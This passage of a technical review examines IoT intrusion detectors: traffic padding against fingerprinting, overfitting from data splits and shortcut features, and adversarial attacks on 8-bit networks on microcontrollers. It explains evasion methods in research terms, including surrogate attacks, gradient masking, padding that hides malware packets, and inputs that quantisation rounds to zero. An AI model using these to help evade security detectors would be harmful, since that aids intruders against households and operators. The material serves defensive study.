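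The extra data or delay needed to hide a device's activity depends on how uneven its traffic is. Suppose a camera sends 5 kB per second when nothing moves and 100 kB per second when it detects motion, which happens for one hour a day. It sends 774 MB a day. To hide the motion completely, it could send 100 kB every second, but that would use 8.64 GB a day, about 11 times as much. It could instead send at its average rate of 9 kB per second and add almost no data, but the last of the hour's video would then arrive about ten hours late, which is too late for a security camera.

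A compromise that uses less data is to imitate activity at random times. Five false hours of motion a day would raise the total to about 2.5 GB, roughly three times the original. An observer would see six active hours and could not tell which one was real without other clues, such as a phone leaving the home.

A small adversarial perturbation would need much less data than sending at a constant rate, but it protects only against the models it fools. In the experiment by Namvar and others, perturbations lowered accuracy from over 90% to between 55% and 75%. That is a successful attack on a company that uses the model to find unauthorised devices, but it only partly protects a resident, because an observer would still identify more than half of the devices. The observer could also defend the model through adversarial training, by retraining it on disguised traffic. Sending at a constant rate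 avoids this weakness because it removes the changes in rate that would reveal activity.

Residents have one advantage over intruders because any wrong label protects them, so they do not need to imitate a particular device. But changing the traffic does not hide the manufacturer code in a network address, which identifies the maker, or the hardware flaws that affect a wearable's signal, which remain even if the wearable regularly changes its Bluetooth address.

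A home gateway can disguise traffic with padding after its intrusion detector has examined the original packets, so that the internet provider sees only the disguised ones. This does not protect against a neighbour who listens to the radio signals inside the home. That protection requires each device to disguise its own transmissions, which means the household's detector must also work with disguised traffic. Malware could exploit this by replacing some of the padding with its own packets, leaving the total rate unchanged.

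## Overfitting to the devices and the laboratory

The radio classifier that learnt features of its surroundings as well as its transmitters had overfitted. An intrusion detector can also overfit to the devices and laboratory that supplied its training data. It may label over 99% of test records correctly and still fail on a camera in another household. Whether a test exposes this depends mostly on how the researchers split their data into training and test sets.

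### Near copies in the test set

In *IoT Botnet Attack Detection Based on Optimized Extreme Gradient Boosting*, Alqahtani, Mathkour and Ben Ismail (2020) reached 99.96% accuracy on N-BaIoT with only three of its 115 features. The three are two packet counts and a mean packet size, all from the one-minute window. One count groups packets by the sender's IP address and the other by its IP and hardware addresses together, so the two counts are probably almost always equal and the detector in effect needs only two numbers.

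Alqahtani and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation. They split the N-BaIoT records at random into ten parts and tested a model on each part after training it on the other nine. Accuracy was between 99.95% and 99.97% every time, and they take this stability as evidence against overfitting. But each part contains near copies of records in the other nine.

The copies arise because each record describes a packet by the traffic that came before it. In the one-minute window, λ is 0.01, so the running totals lose 0.7% of their weight each second. In a flood of 1,000 packets a second, the count settles at about 144,000, and one more packet barely changes it. Even in the shortest window, where λ is 5, a new packet makes up only about 0.35% of the count.

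A random 80/20 split puts both neighbours of a test record in the test set only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). The other 96% of test records have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data, and with ten-fold cross-validation the share is 99%. A program that memorised the training records and gave each test record the label of the closest one would therefore score very well. Alqahtani and colleagues first discarded many attack records to even out the classes, but records in a flood attack follow each other so quickly that the next remaining one is still nearly identical.

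Rey, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning for Malware Detection in IoT Devices*, recognised this problem and split each N-BaIoT file by time. When training on labelled attacks, they used the first 79% of the records, skipped 1% and tested on the last 20%. However, because the gap is a share of the records, it can be very short. If a file holds 100,000 flood packets sent at 1,000 a second, the gap lasts one second, and every one-minute window in the test part still includes packets from the training part. A gap of several minutes would be safer, but some recordings may be too short for one.

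Even a clean split by time leaves a lot in common between the two sides.

| Split | What training and test data still share |
|---|---|
| Random | Near copies, devices, attack runs and laboratory |
| By time | Devices, laboratory and often the same attack run |
| By device | Laboratory and attack software |
| By dataset | Little beyond the definitions of features and labels |

### Testing on an unfamiliar device

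Rey and colleagues also trained models on eight of the nine devices and tested them on the ninth, leaving out each device in turn. For comparison, they trained models on one device each. The table gives the results for autoencoders, which learn only from normal traffic.

| Training data | Tested on | Attacks caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| One device | The same device | 88.0% | 2.6% |
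| One device | A new device | 87.8% | 40.3% |
| Eight devices, pooled | The same eight | 99.98% | 4.4% |
| Eight devices, pooled | A new device | 99.98% | 7.2% |

An autoencoder trained on one device raised false alarms on about 40% of normal records from another. Training on pooled data from eight devices cut this to 7.2% but increased false alarms on devices seen in training. The pooled data had eight times as many records as well as more variety, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Still, adding seven new devices probably helped much more than adding thousands of nearly identical records from the same device would have.

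Networks trained on labelled attacks did far better. In a version of the data with 95% normal traffic, networks trained on one device averaged 99.92% accuracy on that device and 98.59% on a new one. This is evidence that a detector can work on unfamiliar products, probably because the devices shared the same malware (BASHLITE on all nine, Mirai on seven), so the attacks looked alike even where the normal traffic did not. But the false alarm rate rose about 17-fold, from 0.08% to 1.37%, which a household would notice more than the small fall in accuracy. Training on eight devices reduced that rate to 0.60%.

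All nine devices were in one laboratory, and homes introduce further differences. In *Managing Networked IoT Assets Using Practical and Scalable Traffic Inference*, Pashamokhtari (2023) used over six million flow records from 12 households and found that models that recognised devices in one home did worse in others. Their performance also declined over time in the original home.

### Another session, another network

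Some datasets contain several recordings of the same attack, so researchers can train on one session and test on another. Kostas, Just and Lones (2024) did this in *IoTGeM* with eight kinds of model for each attack, then tested the same models on a different dataset. The table shows F1 scores for the neural network and the random forest under ten-fold cross-validation (CV), on a new session and on a different dataset.

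| Attack | Network, CV | New session | New dataset | Forest, CV | New session | New dataset |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SYN flood | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.333 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| UDP flood | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.812 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.377 |
| HTTP flood | 0.985 | 0.930 | 0.388 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Port scan | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.862 |

Results on the new session gave almost no indication of the failures on the new dataset. For SYN floods, which consist of requests to open connections, the network's F1 was 0.333. A classifier that always gives the same answer gets this score when half of the records are attacks and F1 is averaged over both classes, because one class has an F1 of 0.667 and the other has 0. The network had probably stopped distinguishing the classes altogether.

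The paper's headline results, the best among eight models, are much better, with an F1 of 0.99 for five types of attack and 0.94 for UDP floods on unfamiliar datasets. Naive Bayes, a simple method that treats features as independent, achieved the 0.94 but scored only 0.669 in cross-validation. XGBoost had perfect scores in cross-validation and on the new session, then fell to 0.218 on the other dataset. A developer without that dataset would have had little reason to choose naive Bayes, so the 0.94 shows that a transferable detector exists but not that developers would find it with the usual tests.

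Flaws in the data can look like overfitting. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) tested tree-based models on conventional network traffic. On CIC-IDS2017, the best F1 was 0.997 with a random split but only 0.596 when the test set contained whole attack campaigns absent from training. The same kind of test on a corrected version of the dataset gave 0.949. Wrong labels and badly reconstructed flows therefore seem to account for much of the fall, although the corrected version also left out failed attacks, which may have made the task easier. *BRIDGE and TCH-Net* mentions an earlier audit by Engelen and others that found labelling errors in the original dataset. Some of the held-out campaigns also used tools missing from the training data, which made the test harder than just removing near copies would.

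The largest drops in performance come from industrial IoT data. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (Hakim, Uddin and Anich, 2026) trained a decision tree and three tiny neural networks on Edge-IIoTset. Their F1 was about 0.97 on held-out records from that dataset, but fell to 0.18–0.28 on Gotham, a dataset with 104 devices, and to 0.09–0.13 on WUSTL-IIoT-2021.

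The rarity of attacks in WUSTL explains little of the loss in F1. F1 falls when attacks are rarer, and they made up only 7.3% of the WUSTL records, compared with about half of the first test set. But with the same detection and false alarm rates as on the first test set, F1 on WUSTL would still have been about 0.93. Judging by the paper's figures, all four models flagged 98 or 99% of WUSTL's normal traffic as attacks. On Gotham, the tree flagged 57% of both attacks and normal records, so it did no better than guessing. The LSTM did best there, flagging 61% of attacks and 34% of normal records.

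Hakim and colleagues also report that WUSTL looks easier than Gotham when the classes are balanced, reversing the order of difficulty. But their accuracy, precision and recall imply that the "balanced" samples contained about 37% attacks for WUSTL and 10% for Gotham, and this difference probably explains the reversal.

Some of the failure comes from mismatched features rather than overfitting. The researchers kept only 16 yes-or-no features so that they could use the same ones on every dataset. WUSTL lacks the four that describe TCP flags, so they filled these with zeros. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with two other datasets that share only seven features. A naive Bayes model trained on UNSW-NB15 caught only 5.41% of the attacks in TON_IoT. *Exploring Robust Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes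 a cleaner design, in which the same software extracts features from both the training and test traffic.

### Shortcuts that an attacker can use

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with the attack. In *Individual Packet Features are a Risk to Model Generalisation*, Kostas, Just and Lones (2024) trained a decision tree to detect a UDP flood from packet size alone. Its accuracy was 100% in cross-validation and on another session with similar packet sizes, but 3.2% on a session with different sizes. Recall on that session, averaged over the two classes, was exactly 50%, so the tree must have given every packet the same label, presumably "normal".

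Nobody was trying to deceive that tree, but an attacker who knew about the shortcut could do so by adding a few bytes to each flood packet, which would leave the flood just as harmful. This is the most direct connection between overfitting and evasion. A gradient attack does not need anyone to identify the shortcut, because the features a network relies on most tend to have large gradients, and the attack follows those gradients automatically.

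Some shortcuts rely on features that a sender can't control. In *Kitsune*'s Mirai recording, every packet before a certain moment is labelled normal and every later packet is labelled an attack, so a tree using only the timestamp reached 99.7% accuracy. A gradient attack can change the timestamp, or the row identifiers in BoT-IoT, but a botnet operator can't, so these features make feature-space attacks look more dangerous than they are. A detector that relies on the timestamp is also useless after the recording ends, even if no one attacks the detector.

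Removing an obvious shortcut from the data may leave a less obvious one. Earlier work had shown that port numbers could reveal the label in benchmark data, so Hakim and colleagues replaced them with four broad categories. The models then relied on the categories. The decision tree's most influential feature was the absence of a destination port, which was missing from 40.5% of attack records in Edge-IIoTset, compared with 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL.

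That feature may partly be a recording error. Every TCP packet has a destination port, and only about 11.6% of the Edge-IIoTset records used another protocol. Attacks were about half of the data, so attack records without a port made up roughly 20% of the total. At least two-fifths of those records must therefore have been labelled TCP, which means that either their port or their protocol was wrong. The tree had learnt to detect attacks partly from this error, and the feature would not help it detect an attack whose port was recorded correctly.

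A model that performs better on a new network is not necessarily more resistant to perturbations. Hakim and colleagues attacked each model with HopSkipJump, a black-box method that repeatedly queries a model to find a small change to the input that alters the model's label. The LSTM and the fully connected network performed best on Gotham, but their accuracy fell to 6% under attack, while the tree and the convolutional network kept about half of theirs.

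Four models, 100 records and a single run are too little evidence to establish the paper's conclusion that robustness and transfer to other networks are unrelated. Like Carlini-Wagner, HopSkipJump sets no fixed limit on its changes, and it can give a yes-or-no feature an impossible value such as 0.4.

### When adversarial training overfits

Adversarial training should reduce a network's dependence on features that are easy to change, but it can lead to its own form of overfitting, called robust overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, trained image classifiers on PGD perturbations and tracked their adversarial accuracy. It kept rising on the training images, but on new images it peaked partway through training and then fell by several percentage points.

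The network has to assign the correct label to each training example and every permitted variation of it. It can do this by fitting the area around each example so closely that what it learns does not carry over to new ones. Stopping training near peak performance recovered most of the lost performance. Rice and colleagues also tried weight penalties and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) separately, and neither improved much on early stopping.

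Whether this happens with IoT traffic seems to be an open question. Testing it requires measuring adversarial accuracy on new records after each pass through the training data. Sheikh, Vitorino, Sánchez Sánchez and their colleagues compared finished models, so their results cannot show whether this accuracy peaked and then declined during training. Zakariyya and colleagues compared 10 and 100 passes, but without adversarial training.

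Robust overfitting seems likely in this field because many studies train on fixed sets of adversarial records, which are easier to memorise than fresh ones, and because N-BaIoT's millions of records contain far fewer distinct situations. A random split could hide the problem, because a network that had memorised the area around each training record would also do well on near copies of those records in the test set. A better test would attack records from a device left out of training after each training pass.

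### Which remedies help

The standard remedies for overfitting limit how closely a network can fit its training data. They include weight penalties, pruning, early stopping and dropout, which randomly switches off units at each training step so that the network cannot depend on just a few.

All of these methods need validation data (records kept out of training) to decide how strongly to apply them or when to stop. If the validation records come from the same device and laboratory as the training records, the best setting will be the one that suits that laboratory. Meidan and colleagues took their second set of normal traffic from the same device, so it could limit memorisation of individual records but could not be used to test whether the model suited another doorbell. Validating on a device left out of training would make early stopping much more informative.

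These methods also cannot distinguish a shortcut from a real sign of an attack, since both reduce the error on laboratory data. A weight penalty may even favour the shortcut, because one feature that separates the classes perfectly can need less total weight than several weaker ones.

Changing the data has better support. In the experiment by Rey and colleagues, training autoencoders on eight devices instead of one cut false alarms on a new device from 40.3% to 7.2%. *IoTGeM* also uses outside data, testing features on a different dataset and discarding those that fail. It then searches for the set that works best on that dataset with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates.

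The results also depended on the kind of feature. With statistics from short runs of packets, the random forest had an F1 of 1.000 for SYN floods on an unfamiliar dataset. With statistics from whole flows, chosen by the same procedure, its F1 was 0.000, although its cross-validation score had been 0.992.

A small sample of labelled records from the new network can help, but not reliably. When Hakim and colleagues retrained their models with samples from Gotham, the decision tree's F1 rose from 0.17 to 0.64 with 14,805 records. The LSTM reached 0.585 with 2,961 records but fell to 0.429 with more, and the convolutional network did not improve. The tree trained on the old and new data together, while the neural networks continued training on the new data alone, so the comparison does not show that trees adapt better. If the researchers split Gotham at random, near copies of training records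 in the test set may also have inflated the gains.

Reducing overfitting also helps protect privacy, because a model that has memorised its training records is more likely to reveal whose they were.

### Does a smaller model solve both problems?

A small model has less room to memorise, and Campos found some support for this in tree-based models. Trees with at most three levels of decisions were better than trees with up to ten at separating attacks from normal traffic in unfamiliar campaigns in five of six comparisons. On the corrected dataset, XGBoost scored 0.949 with the shallow trees and 0.863 with the deep ones. The exception was the random forest on the original CIC-IDS2017 data, where deeper trees raised F1 from 0.289 to 0.519.

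But a model needs very few parameters to learn a shortcut, so even a tiny one can overfit to a laboratory. The tree that fell from 100% to 3.2% used a single feature. The fully connected network of Hakim and colleagues has only 426 parameters and trained on about 210,000 records, so it could not have memorised them one by one. It was 97.2% accurate on unused records from the same dataset, but it flagged 99% of normal traffic on WUSTL. The experiment included no large network, so it does not show whether one would have done better or worse.

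The evidence that smaller models are more robust is weaker still. Zakariyya and colleagues presented their penalised network as both efficient and robust, but it labels almost everything "attack", so it supports neither claim. In the HopSkipJump test, the 4.7 KB fully connected network fell to 6% accuracy, while the 4.8 KB convolutional network kept about half of its accuracy. Their design, or how the attack worked on each, mattered far more than their size.

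With adversarial training, a larger network may even be better. Rice and colleagues found that wider image classifiers reached higher adversarial accuracy, although they still overfitted. A robust network has to keep its decision boundary away from every training example. This can require a more complicated boundary than labelling the examples correctly does, and a network of 426 numbers may be too small to represent it.

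## Quantised networks on microcontrollers

Many connected devices run on microcontrollers, small chips that combine a processor with a little memory. The network that Zakariyya and colleagues trained on N-BaIoT has 115 inputs, four hidden layers of 128 units and one output, which gives it 64,000 weights and 513 added constants. At 32 bits each, these take up about 258 KB, which would fill the flash of the smallest constrained devices and leave no room for the program. At 8 bits, they take up 65 KB. Working memory is less of a problem, because the chip can read the weights from flash and only has to hold the outputs of two neighbouring layers, at most 256 numbers.

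The larger boards that Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give as examples in *TinyML Security* have 1 to 2 MB of storage, enough for the 32-bit version. Developers often use 8 bits anyway because integer arithmetic is faster (two to four times, according to *A lightweight intrusion detection method for IoT based on deep learning*). Using fewer than 8 bits saves more storage but makes the network much less accurate.

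### From 32 bits to 8

Quantisation replaces each number v with a small integer q:

q = round(v/s + z), limited to the range from −128 to 127

The scale s is the size of one step, and the zero point z is the integer that stands for zero. To convert an integer q back to a real number, the program calculates s · (q − z).

Suppose the values entering a layer range from −1.00 to 1.55. The 256 available integers have 255 steps between them, so s is 2.55/255 = 0.01. For −1.00 to become −128, z must be −28. The value 0.374 then becomes 0.374/0.01 − 28 = 9.4, which rounds to 9. Converting back gives 0.01 × (9 + 28) = 0.37, so rounding introduces an error of 0.004. Every other value between 0.365 and 0.375 also becomes 9.

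A developer can quantise a network by rounding its values after training, or by simulating the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it. In *A Quantized VAE-MLP Botnet Detection Model*, Wasswa, Abbass and Lynar (2025) tried both methods on the N-BaIoT dataset, using a detector that compresses 115 features to eight numbers before classifying the traffic. Rounding after training lowered accuracy from 99.80% to 99.71%, which means about 45% more errors. Simulating the rounding during training gave only 96.83%, although that method is meant to preserve accuracy.

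The finished network shrank from 431 KB to 21 KB. Going from 32 bits to 8 explains only a factor of four, so the rest of the 21-fold reduction probably came from the change of file format. The fourfold saving is typical. *ExLightNet*, a detector for IoT gateways, shrank from 162 KB to 37 KB when its developers stored the weights at 8 bits, and its macro F1 fell by at most 0.007.

### Why rounding hides the gradient

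Rounding removes the slope that a gradient attack follows. In the example above, raising the value from 0.370 to 0.371 has no effect because both become 9, so the gradient is zero. At 0.375, the integer jumps from 9 to 10 and the gradient is undefined. When a network rounds the outputs of every layer, its loss is also a step function, with many more steps.

An attacker who can't calculate the gradient may estimate it by comparing the outputs f for two nearby inputs:

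slope ≈ (f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h

If f(x) is x rounded to the nearest 0.01, its average slope is 1, the same as that of the unrounded value. An attacker can estimate this slope by dividing f(x + h) − f(x − h) by 2h. With h = 0.0001, the estimate is 0 at x = 0.370 and 0.01/0.0002 = 50 at x = 0.375, and neither is useful to the attacker. With h = 0.01, a whole rounding step, the estimate at 0.370 is correct, so an attacker can still recover the slope by measuring it over a long enough distance.

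Researchers call this problem gradient masking. A harmful perturbation exists, but the attack fails because it can't find the right direction. A network with masked gradients can do well in a robustness test and still fail against an attacker who gets the direction from another source.

Rounding also changes the perturbation. Lowering 0.374 by 0.008 has no effect, because the result still becomes 9. Raising it by 0.002 moves it to the next integer, which represents 0.38, so the change becomes 0.01. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) reports that, overall, rounding reduces small perturbations to images and magnifies large ones.

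### Three small networks, ten attacks

*David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024) is the most thorough test on networks of this size. It compares 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit versions of three image classifiers under ten attacks. One classifier sorts the tiny pictures of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, one detects whether a picture contains a person, and one recognises four diseases of coffee plants. Quantisation barely affected clean accuracy, which on CIFAR-10 was 88.3% at 32 bits and 87.5% at 8 bits.

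Four of the attacks need only the network's outputs. ZOO estimates gradients with the formula above. The Square attack adds random coloured squares and keeps those that increase the error. Both use the network's confidence scores. The Boundary attack and GeoDA use only the labels and search for the point where the label changes. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 and includes two versions of the Square attack. The last column gives the 8-bit network's accuracy on images that Costa and Pinto had generated using the 32-bit version.

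| Attack | 32-bit network | 8-bit, attacked directly | 8-bit, images prepared on the 32-bit version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ZOO | 24.7% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square, limit on each value | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Square, limit on total change | 47.3% | 67.8% | 56.3% |
| Boundary | 7.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| GeoDA | 11.0% | 13.0% | 66.2% |

For each of the first three attacks, images prepared on the 32-bit network did more damage to the 8-bit network than images prepared on the 8-bit network itself. The direct attacks therefore missed harmful perturbations, although they made the 8-bit network look far more robust. ZOO did not alter any pixels. Costa and Pinto also estimated gradients for the CIFAR-10 networks and found that 70% of the entries were zero at 32 bits and 88% at 8 bits. They attribute the failures to gradient masking. Their settings may also have contributed, because they tuned each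 attack on the 32-bit network and kept the same settings for the other networks.

The other six attacks require the weights. Costa and Pinto could not run them on the 8-bit networks, so they prepared the images on the 32-bit versions and then rounded the image values. The success of this method varied enormously. The table shows the four attacks that spread their changes fairly evenly over the image. Its second column gives the total change divided by the number of altered values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

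| Attack | Average change per value | 32-bit network | 8-bit network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepFool | 0.0010 | 6.6% | 78.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, smallest total change | 0.0010 | 0.0% | 75.7% |
| AutoAttack | 0.0031 | 7.1% | 9.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner, smallest change to any value | 0.0044 | 0.0% | 5.6% |

The size of the rounding step probably explains much of this pattern. If 256 levels cover the range from 0 to 1, one step is 0.0039, and rounding erases any change smaller than half a step, about 0.0020. Rounding would erase most of DeepFool's changes but enlarge those made by AutoAttack, a bundle of four strong attacks, to a full step.

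Rounding of the input can't be the whole explanation, because the 16-bit network still classified 46.1% of DeepFool's images correctly, and its rounding steps are much too fine to erase DeepFool's changes. DeepFool stops as soon as an image crosses the boundary between two classes, so a slight shift in that boundary can put the image back on the correct side.

Costa and Pinto also conclude that the boundaries lie further from the images at lower precision. On CIFAR-10, the Boundary attack needed changes about seven times as large at 8 bits as at 32 (1.38 against 0.19, measured as straight-line distance). But these are only the smallest changes the attack found, and smaller ones may exist. AutoAttack fooled the 8-bit network about 90% of the time with images that had moved by only 0.17 on average before rounding, so the real distance must usually be far below 1.38.

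Another of their explanations, that quantisation changes the direction of the gradients, relies on a doubtful measurement. For CIFAR-10, they report a similarity of 0.00 between the gradients of the 32-bit and 16-bit networks, which would mean the directions had nothing in common. Yet the two networks have almost the same clean accuracy and lose accuracy along the same curve under PGD. Many of the gradients may have been too small to compare.

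### Defences that fit on the chip

Four of the six defences that Costa and Pinto tested change the training, so they add no work when the device runs the network. A defence that worked on a 32-bit network also worked after quantisation. With PGD-based adversarial training, the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network kept 73.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, up from 9.8%, but only 18.0% under the last Carlini-Wagner attack in the table. That attack made larger changes to the images when the network was stronger.

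The other two defences filter the image before it enters the network. Feature Squeezing reduces the number of colour levels and smooths neighbouring pixels. It raised the 8-bit network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 9.8% to 70.6% on CIFAR-10, but only from 9.5% to 14.4% on the coffee plants, where the attack's average change per value was two and a half times as large. Pixel Defend rebuilds the image with a second network, which has over two million parameters, too many for a microcontroller. It also protected less well against most of the attacks.

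These filter results are a best case, because Costa and Pinto prepared all the adversarial images before adding the filter. An attacker who knows about the filter can account for it when calculating them. In person detection, the filter appears to raise clean accuracy from 91.0% to 96.6% at 8 bits. This seems odd because the filter discards detail, so the two figures may come from different sets of images.

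### Attacking through a copy

Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, argue that quantised networks have looked robust largely because researchers attacked them with unsuitable methods. Whether these networks are robust matters for many products, since most accelerators for microcontrollers can run only quantised networks.

Their attacker has temporary access to a device and can observe its labels, but doesn't know the weights. The attacker collects the device's labels for a large set of images and trains an ordinary 32-bit network to give the same labels. This surrogate has no rounding, so FGSM and PGD work on it as usual. The attacker uses them to prepare adversarial images on the surrogate, then gives those images to the device.

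The surrogate doesn't have to match the device's network exactly, because a perturbation that crosses a decision boundary in the surrogate will often cross a similar one in the device's network. The two agreed on about 83% of CIFAR-10 images. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack removed. The figures for Square, Boundary and GeoDA come from Costa and Pinto.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 8-bit | CIFAR-10, 32-bit | Person detection, 8-bit | Person detection, 32-bit |
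|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PGD on a surrogate | 47.3 | 44.6 | 10.4 | 12.1 |
| FGSM on a surrogate | 35.3 | 33.7 | 12.7 | 11.0 |
| Square, limit on total change | 19.7 | 41.0 | 26.4 | 46.0 |
| Boundary | 81.0 | 80.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GeoDA | 74.5 | 77.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

PGD reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 47.3 points, from 85.3% to 38.0%. The best earlier attack that used confidence scores lowered accuracy by only 19.7 points, and the surrogate attack needs only labels.

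The comparison is not quite fair, however, because Huckelberry and colleagues allowed larger changes, which may explain some of the extra damage. They let each value change by about 0.03, three times the limit in the stricter version of the Square attack. The total size of their perturbations could reach 1.74, while those of the other version averaged 0.75.

The attacker also had the same images as the network's developers, because the surrogate was trained on the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set. Someone attacking a commercial product would have to collect similar images, and their surrogate would probably be a worse copy of the network.

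### How much protection rounding gives

In Huckelberry and colleagues' experiments, the surrogate attack damages quantised and 32-bit networks about equally, which casts doubt on their conclusion that it exploits a weakness specific to quantised hardware. On CIFAR-10, PGD removed 47.3 points at 8 bits and 44.6 at 32 bits, a difference that could easily be chance with 1,000 test images. On person detection, PGD did slightly more damage to the 32-bit network. Quantisation does change the performance of the attacks that rely on confidence scores.

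This still supports their main point. If 8-bit networks were much more robust, images prepared on a surrogate should have done much less damage to them. Costa and Pinto's results also support it, since images prepared on the 32-bit version reduced the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 5.6%. The two papers differ more in how they describe their findings than in the findings themselves.

The label-only attacks did more damage on CIFAR-10 than the surrogate, but they need thousands of queries for every image, whereas the surrogate takes 50,000 queries once. If a label-only attack needs 5,000 queries per image, the surrogate needs fewer in total from the eleventh image onwards. An intruder who needs to get past a camera once may prefer the label-only attack, while someone who wants to fool thousands of identical devices would build the surrogate. On the microcontrollers that Huckelberry and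 colleagues timed, collecting the labels took between half an hour and 3.4 hours.

Person detection held up better against the surrogate attacks, losing at most 12.7 points. Poor surrogates may be the reason, because the copies of the person detector were only about 70 to 72% accurate, compared with 85.6% for the original. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest instead that a network with only two classes has a simpler boundary, so an image has to move further to cross it. That seems less likely, because AutoAttack's images, prepared on the 32-bit version, reduced the 8-bit detector's accuracy to 2.2% with tiny changes. The zeros for the label-only attacks probably reflect a problem with those attacks, because they also failed completely on the 32-bit network.

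An attacker who extracts the weights from a device doesn't need a surrogate. The attacker can use the scale and zero point to convert the integers back into ordinary numbers, then calculate gradients. *Lightweight Security-by-Design for TinyML Models in Constrained Embedded Environments* cites work by Maji and others in which power use and timing revealed the structure and weights of networks on small chips. It also cites a test by Shah and others on an ESP32 microcontroller and a Raspberry Pi, where perturbations prepared on a more powerful computer still fooled the network on the device.

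Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023) found in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* that older image experiments gave conflicting results on how quantisation affects robustness. In *Stochastic-Shield* (2021), 8-bit and 32-bit networks were equally vulnerable to FGSM and PGD attacks. In *RobustMQ* (2023), one network became more robust as the number of bits fell. Li, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, trace the contradictions to differences in procedure, especially whether researchers trained the network for robustness and whether they did so before or after quantising it. I would not count 8-bit rounding as a defence in its own right, although it makes some attacks harder.

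### What this means for network traffic

All of these attacks were on images. Researchers, including Wasswa and colleagues on N-BaIoT, have shown that 8-bit traffic detectors can remain accurate on unaltered records. Evidence about attacks on such detectors is much harder to find. Singhal and Kumar note that only a few studies of industrial intrusion detection test robustness rigorously at any precision. Zakariyya and colleagues attacked a network that stored its numbers at 16 bits, but the network labelled nearly every record "attack", so the result does not show how quantisation affects robustness.

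The image results may not apply to network traffic, because rounding affects traffic features differently. An image file already stores colours in 256 levels, so an unaltered value can sit exactly in the middle of a rounding step, where rounding removes any change smaller than half a step. A packet count or mean delay, however, can lie anywhere within its step, sometimes so close to the edge that a tiny change moves it to the next integer.

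Suppose the 115 features share one scale, with steps of 0.2, and an attacker shifts each feature by 0.05. About a quarter of them (29) would round to the next step and move by 0.2 each, for a total shift of about 5.8, the same as without rounding. On traffic data, rounding could therefore lose most of the protection it gave against DeepFool's small changes, though nobody seems to have tested this.

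Extreme values also make quantisation coarser. If byte counts range from zero to 1 GB and the developer scales them evenly, one 8-bit step is about 3.9 MB. Every transfer below roughly 2 MB then rounds to zero, so an attacker can add a megabyte of padding to a small transfer without changing the network's input. Taking logarithms of the counts before quantising them would avoid most of this problem.

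The effect of quantisation also depends on which values are rounded. *ExLightNet* stores only its weights at 8 bits. Costa and Pinto cite work by Bernhard and others in which gradients vanished or exploded when the network also rounded the values passed between layers, but not when it rounded only the weights. A detector like *ExLightNet* therefore probably gets no protection from gradient masking, and a gradient attack should work about as well on it as on the 32-bit version.

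Compression can also harm a detector more than its overall accuracy shows. Biswas (2026), in *Input-Layer Starvation*, removed 80% of the weights from each layer of a small convolutional detector for 34 types of traffic. Even without an adversarial attack, accuracy fell by 16 percentage points, macro F1 halved from 0.542 to 0.271, and the false alarm rate doubled. Pruning left the first layer with 38 of its 192 weights, and leaving that layer unpruned prevented nearly all of the loss. Biswas tested pruning, not quantisation, but an 8-bit detector also needs to be checked on each type of traffic.

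A quantised network's alarm threshold also needs checking, because an 8-bit output has only 256 possible values and many records can share the same score. If 0.5% of normal records get the highest score, any threshold that catches attacks will also flag those records, so the false alarm rate can't be kept to 0.1%.

A manufacturer could test an 8-bit detector's robustness with fairly little effort, because it already has the 32-bit version. It would use the 32-bit version to create perturbed attack records, then count how many the 8-bit detector still catches at its usual threshold. Creating the records using only the 8-bit version could make the detector look much safer than it is.

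## Energy: the cost of defences and attacks that drain batteries

Storing weights at 8 bits can make a detector small enough for a microcontroller, but a battery-powered device also needs the energy to run it. *Evaluating Machine Learning-Driven Intrusion Detection Systems in IoT* (2025) notes that little research exists on the energy use of intrusion detectors, so designers have to base an energy budget on measurements of other small networks.

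### Joules per record

The N-BaIoT detector of Zakariyya and colleagues performs one multiplication per record for each of its 64,000 weights. Zhang, Wijerathne and colleagues (2026) found in *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* that a microcontroller's power hardly changes from one neural network to another. Its energy use therefore depends mainly on how long it computes, so scaling energy by the number of multiplications gives a reasonable first estimate.

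Zhang and colleagues recorded the power that a board with an 80 MHz processor drew while it recognised spoken words. In *Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained Devices with Reservoir Computing*, Angioli, Persson and colleagues (2026) timed an 8-bit autoencoder on a similar processor and multiplied the time by the power given in the chip's datasheet. The autoencoder's layers are mostly 128 units wide, like the detector's, so it is the closest match. In *On-Device Inference versus Wireless Streaming*, Ibrahim, Alkanat and colleagues (2025) measured a heart-monitoring network but counted only the power drawn beyond what the processor uses when awake and idle.

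| Measurement | Energy per inference | Multiplications | Scaled to 64,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zhang and colleagues, plain C code | 54.2 mJ | 336,000 | 10.3 mJ |
| Zhang and colleagues, optimised library | 5.1 mJ | 336,000 | 0.97 mJ |
| Angioli and colleagues | 1.83 mJ | 264,000 | 0.44 mJ |
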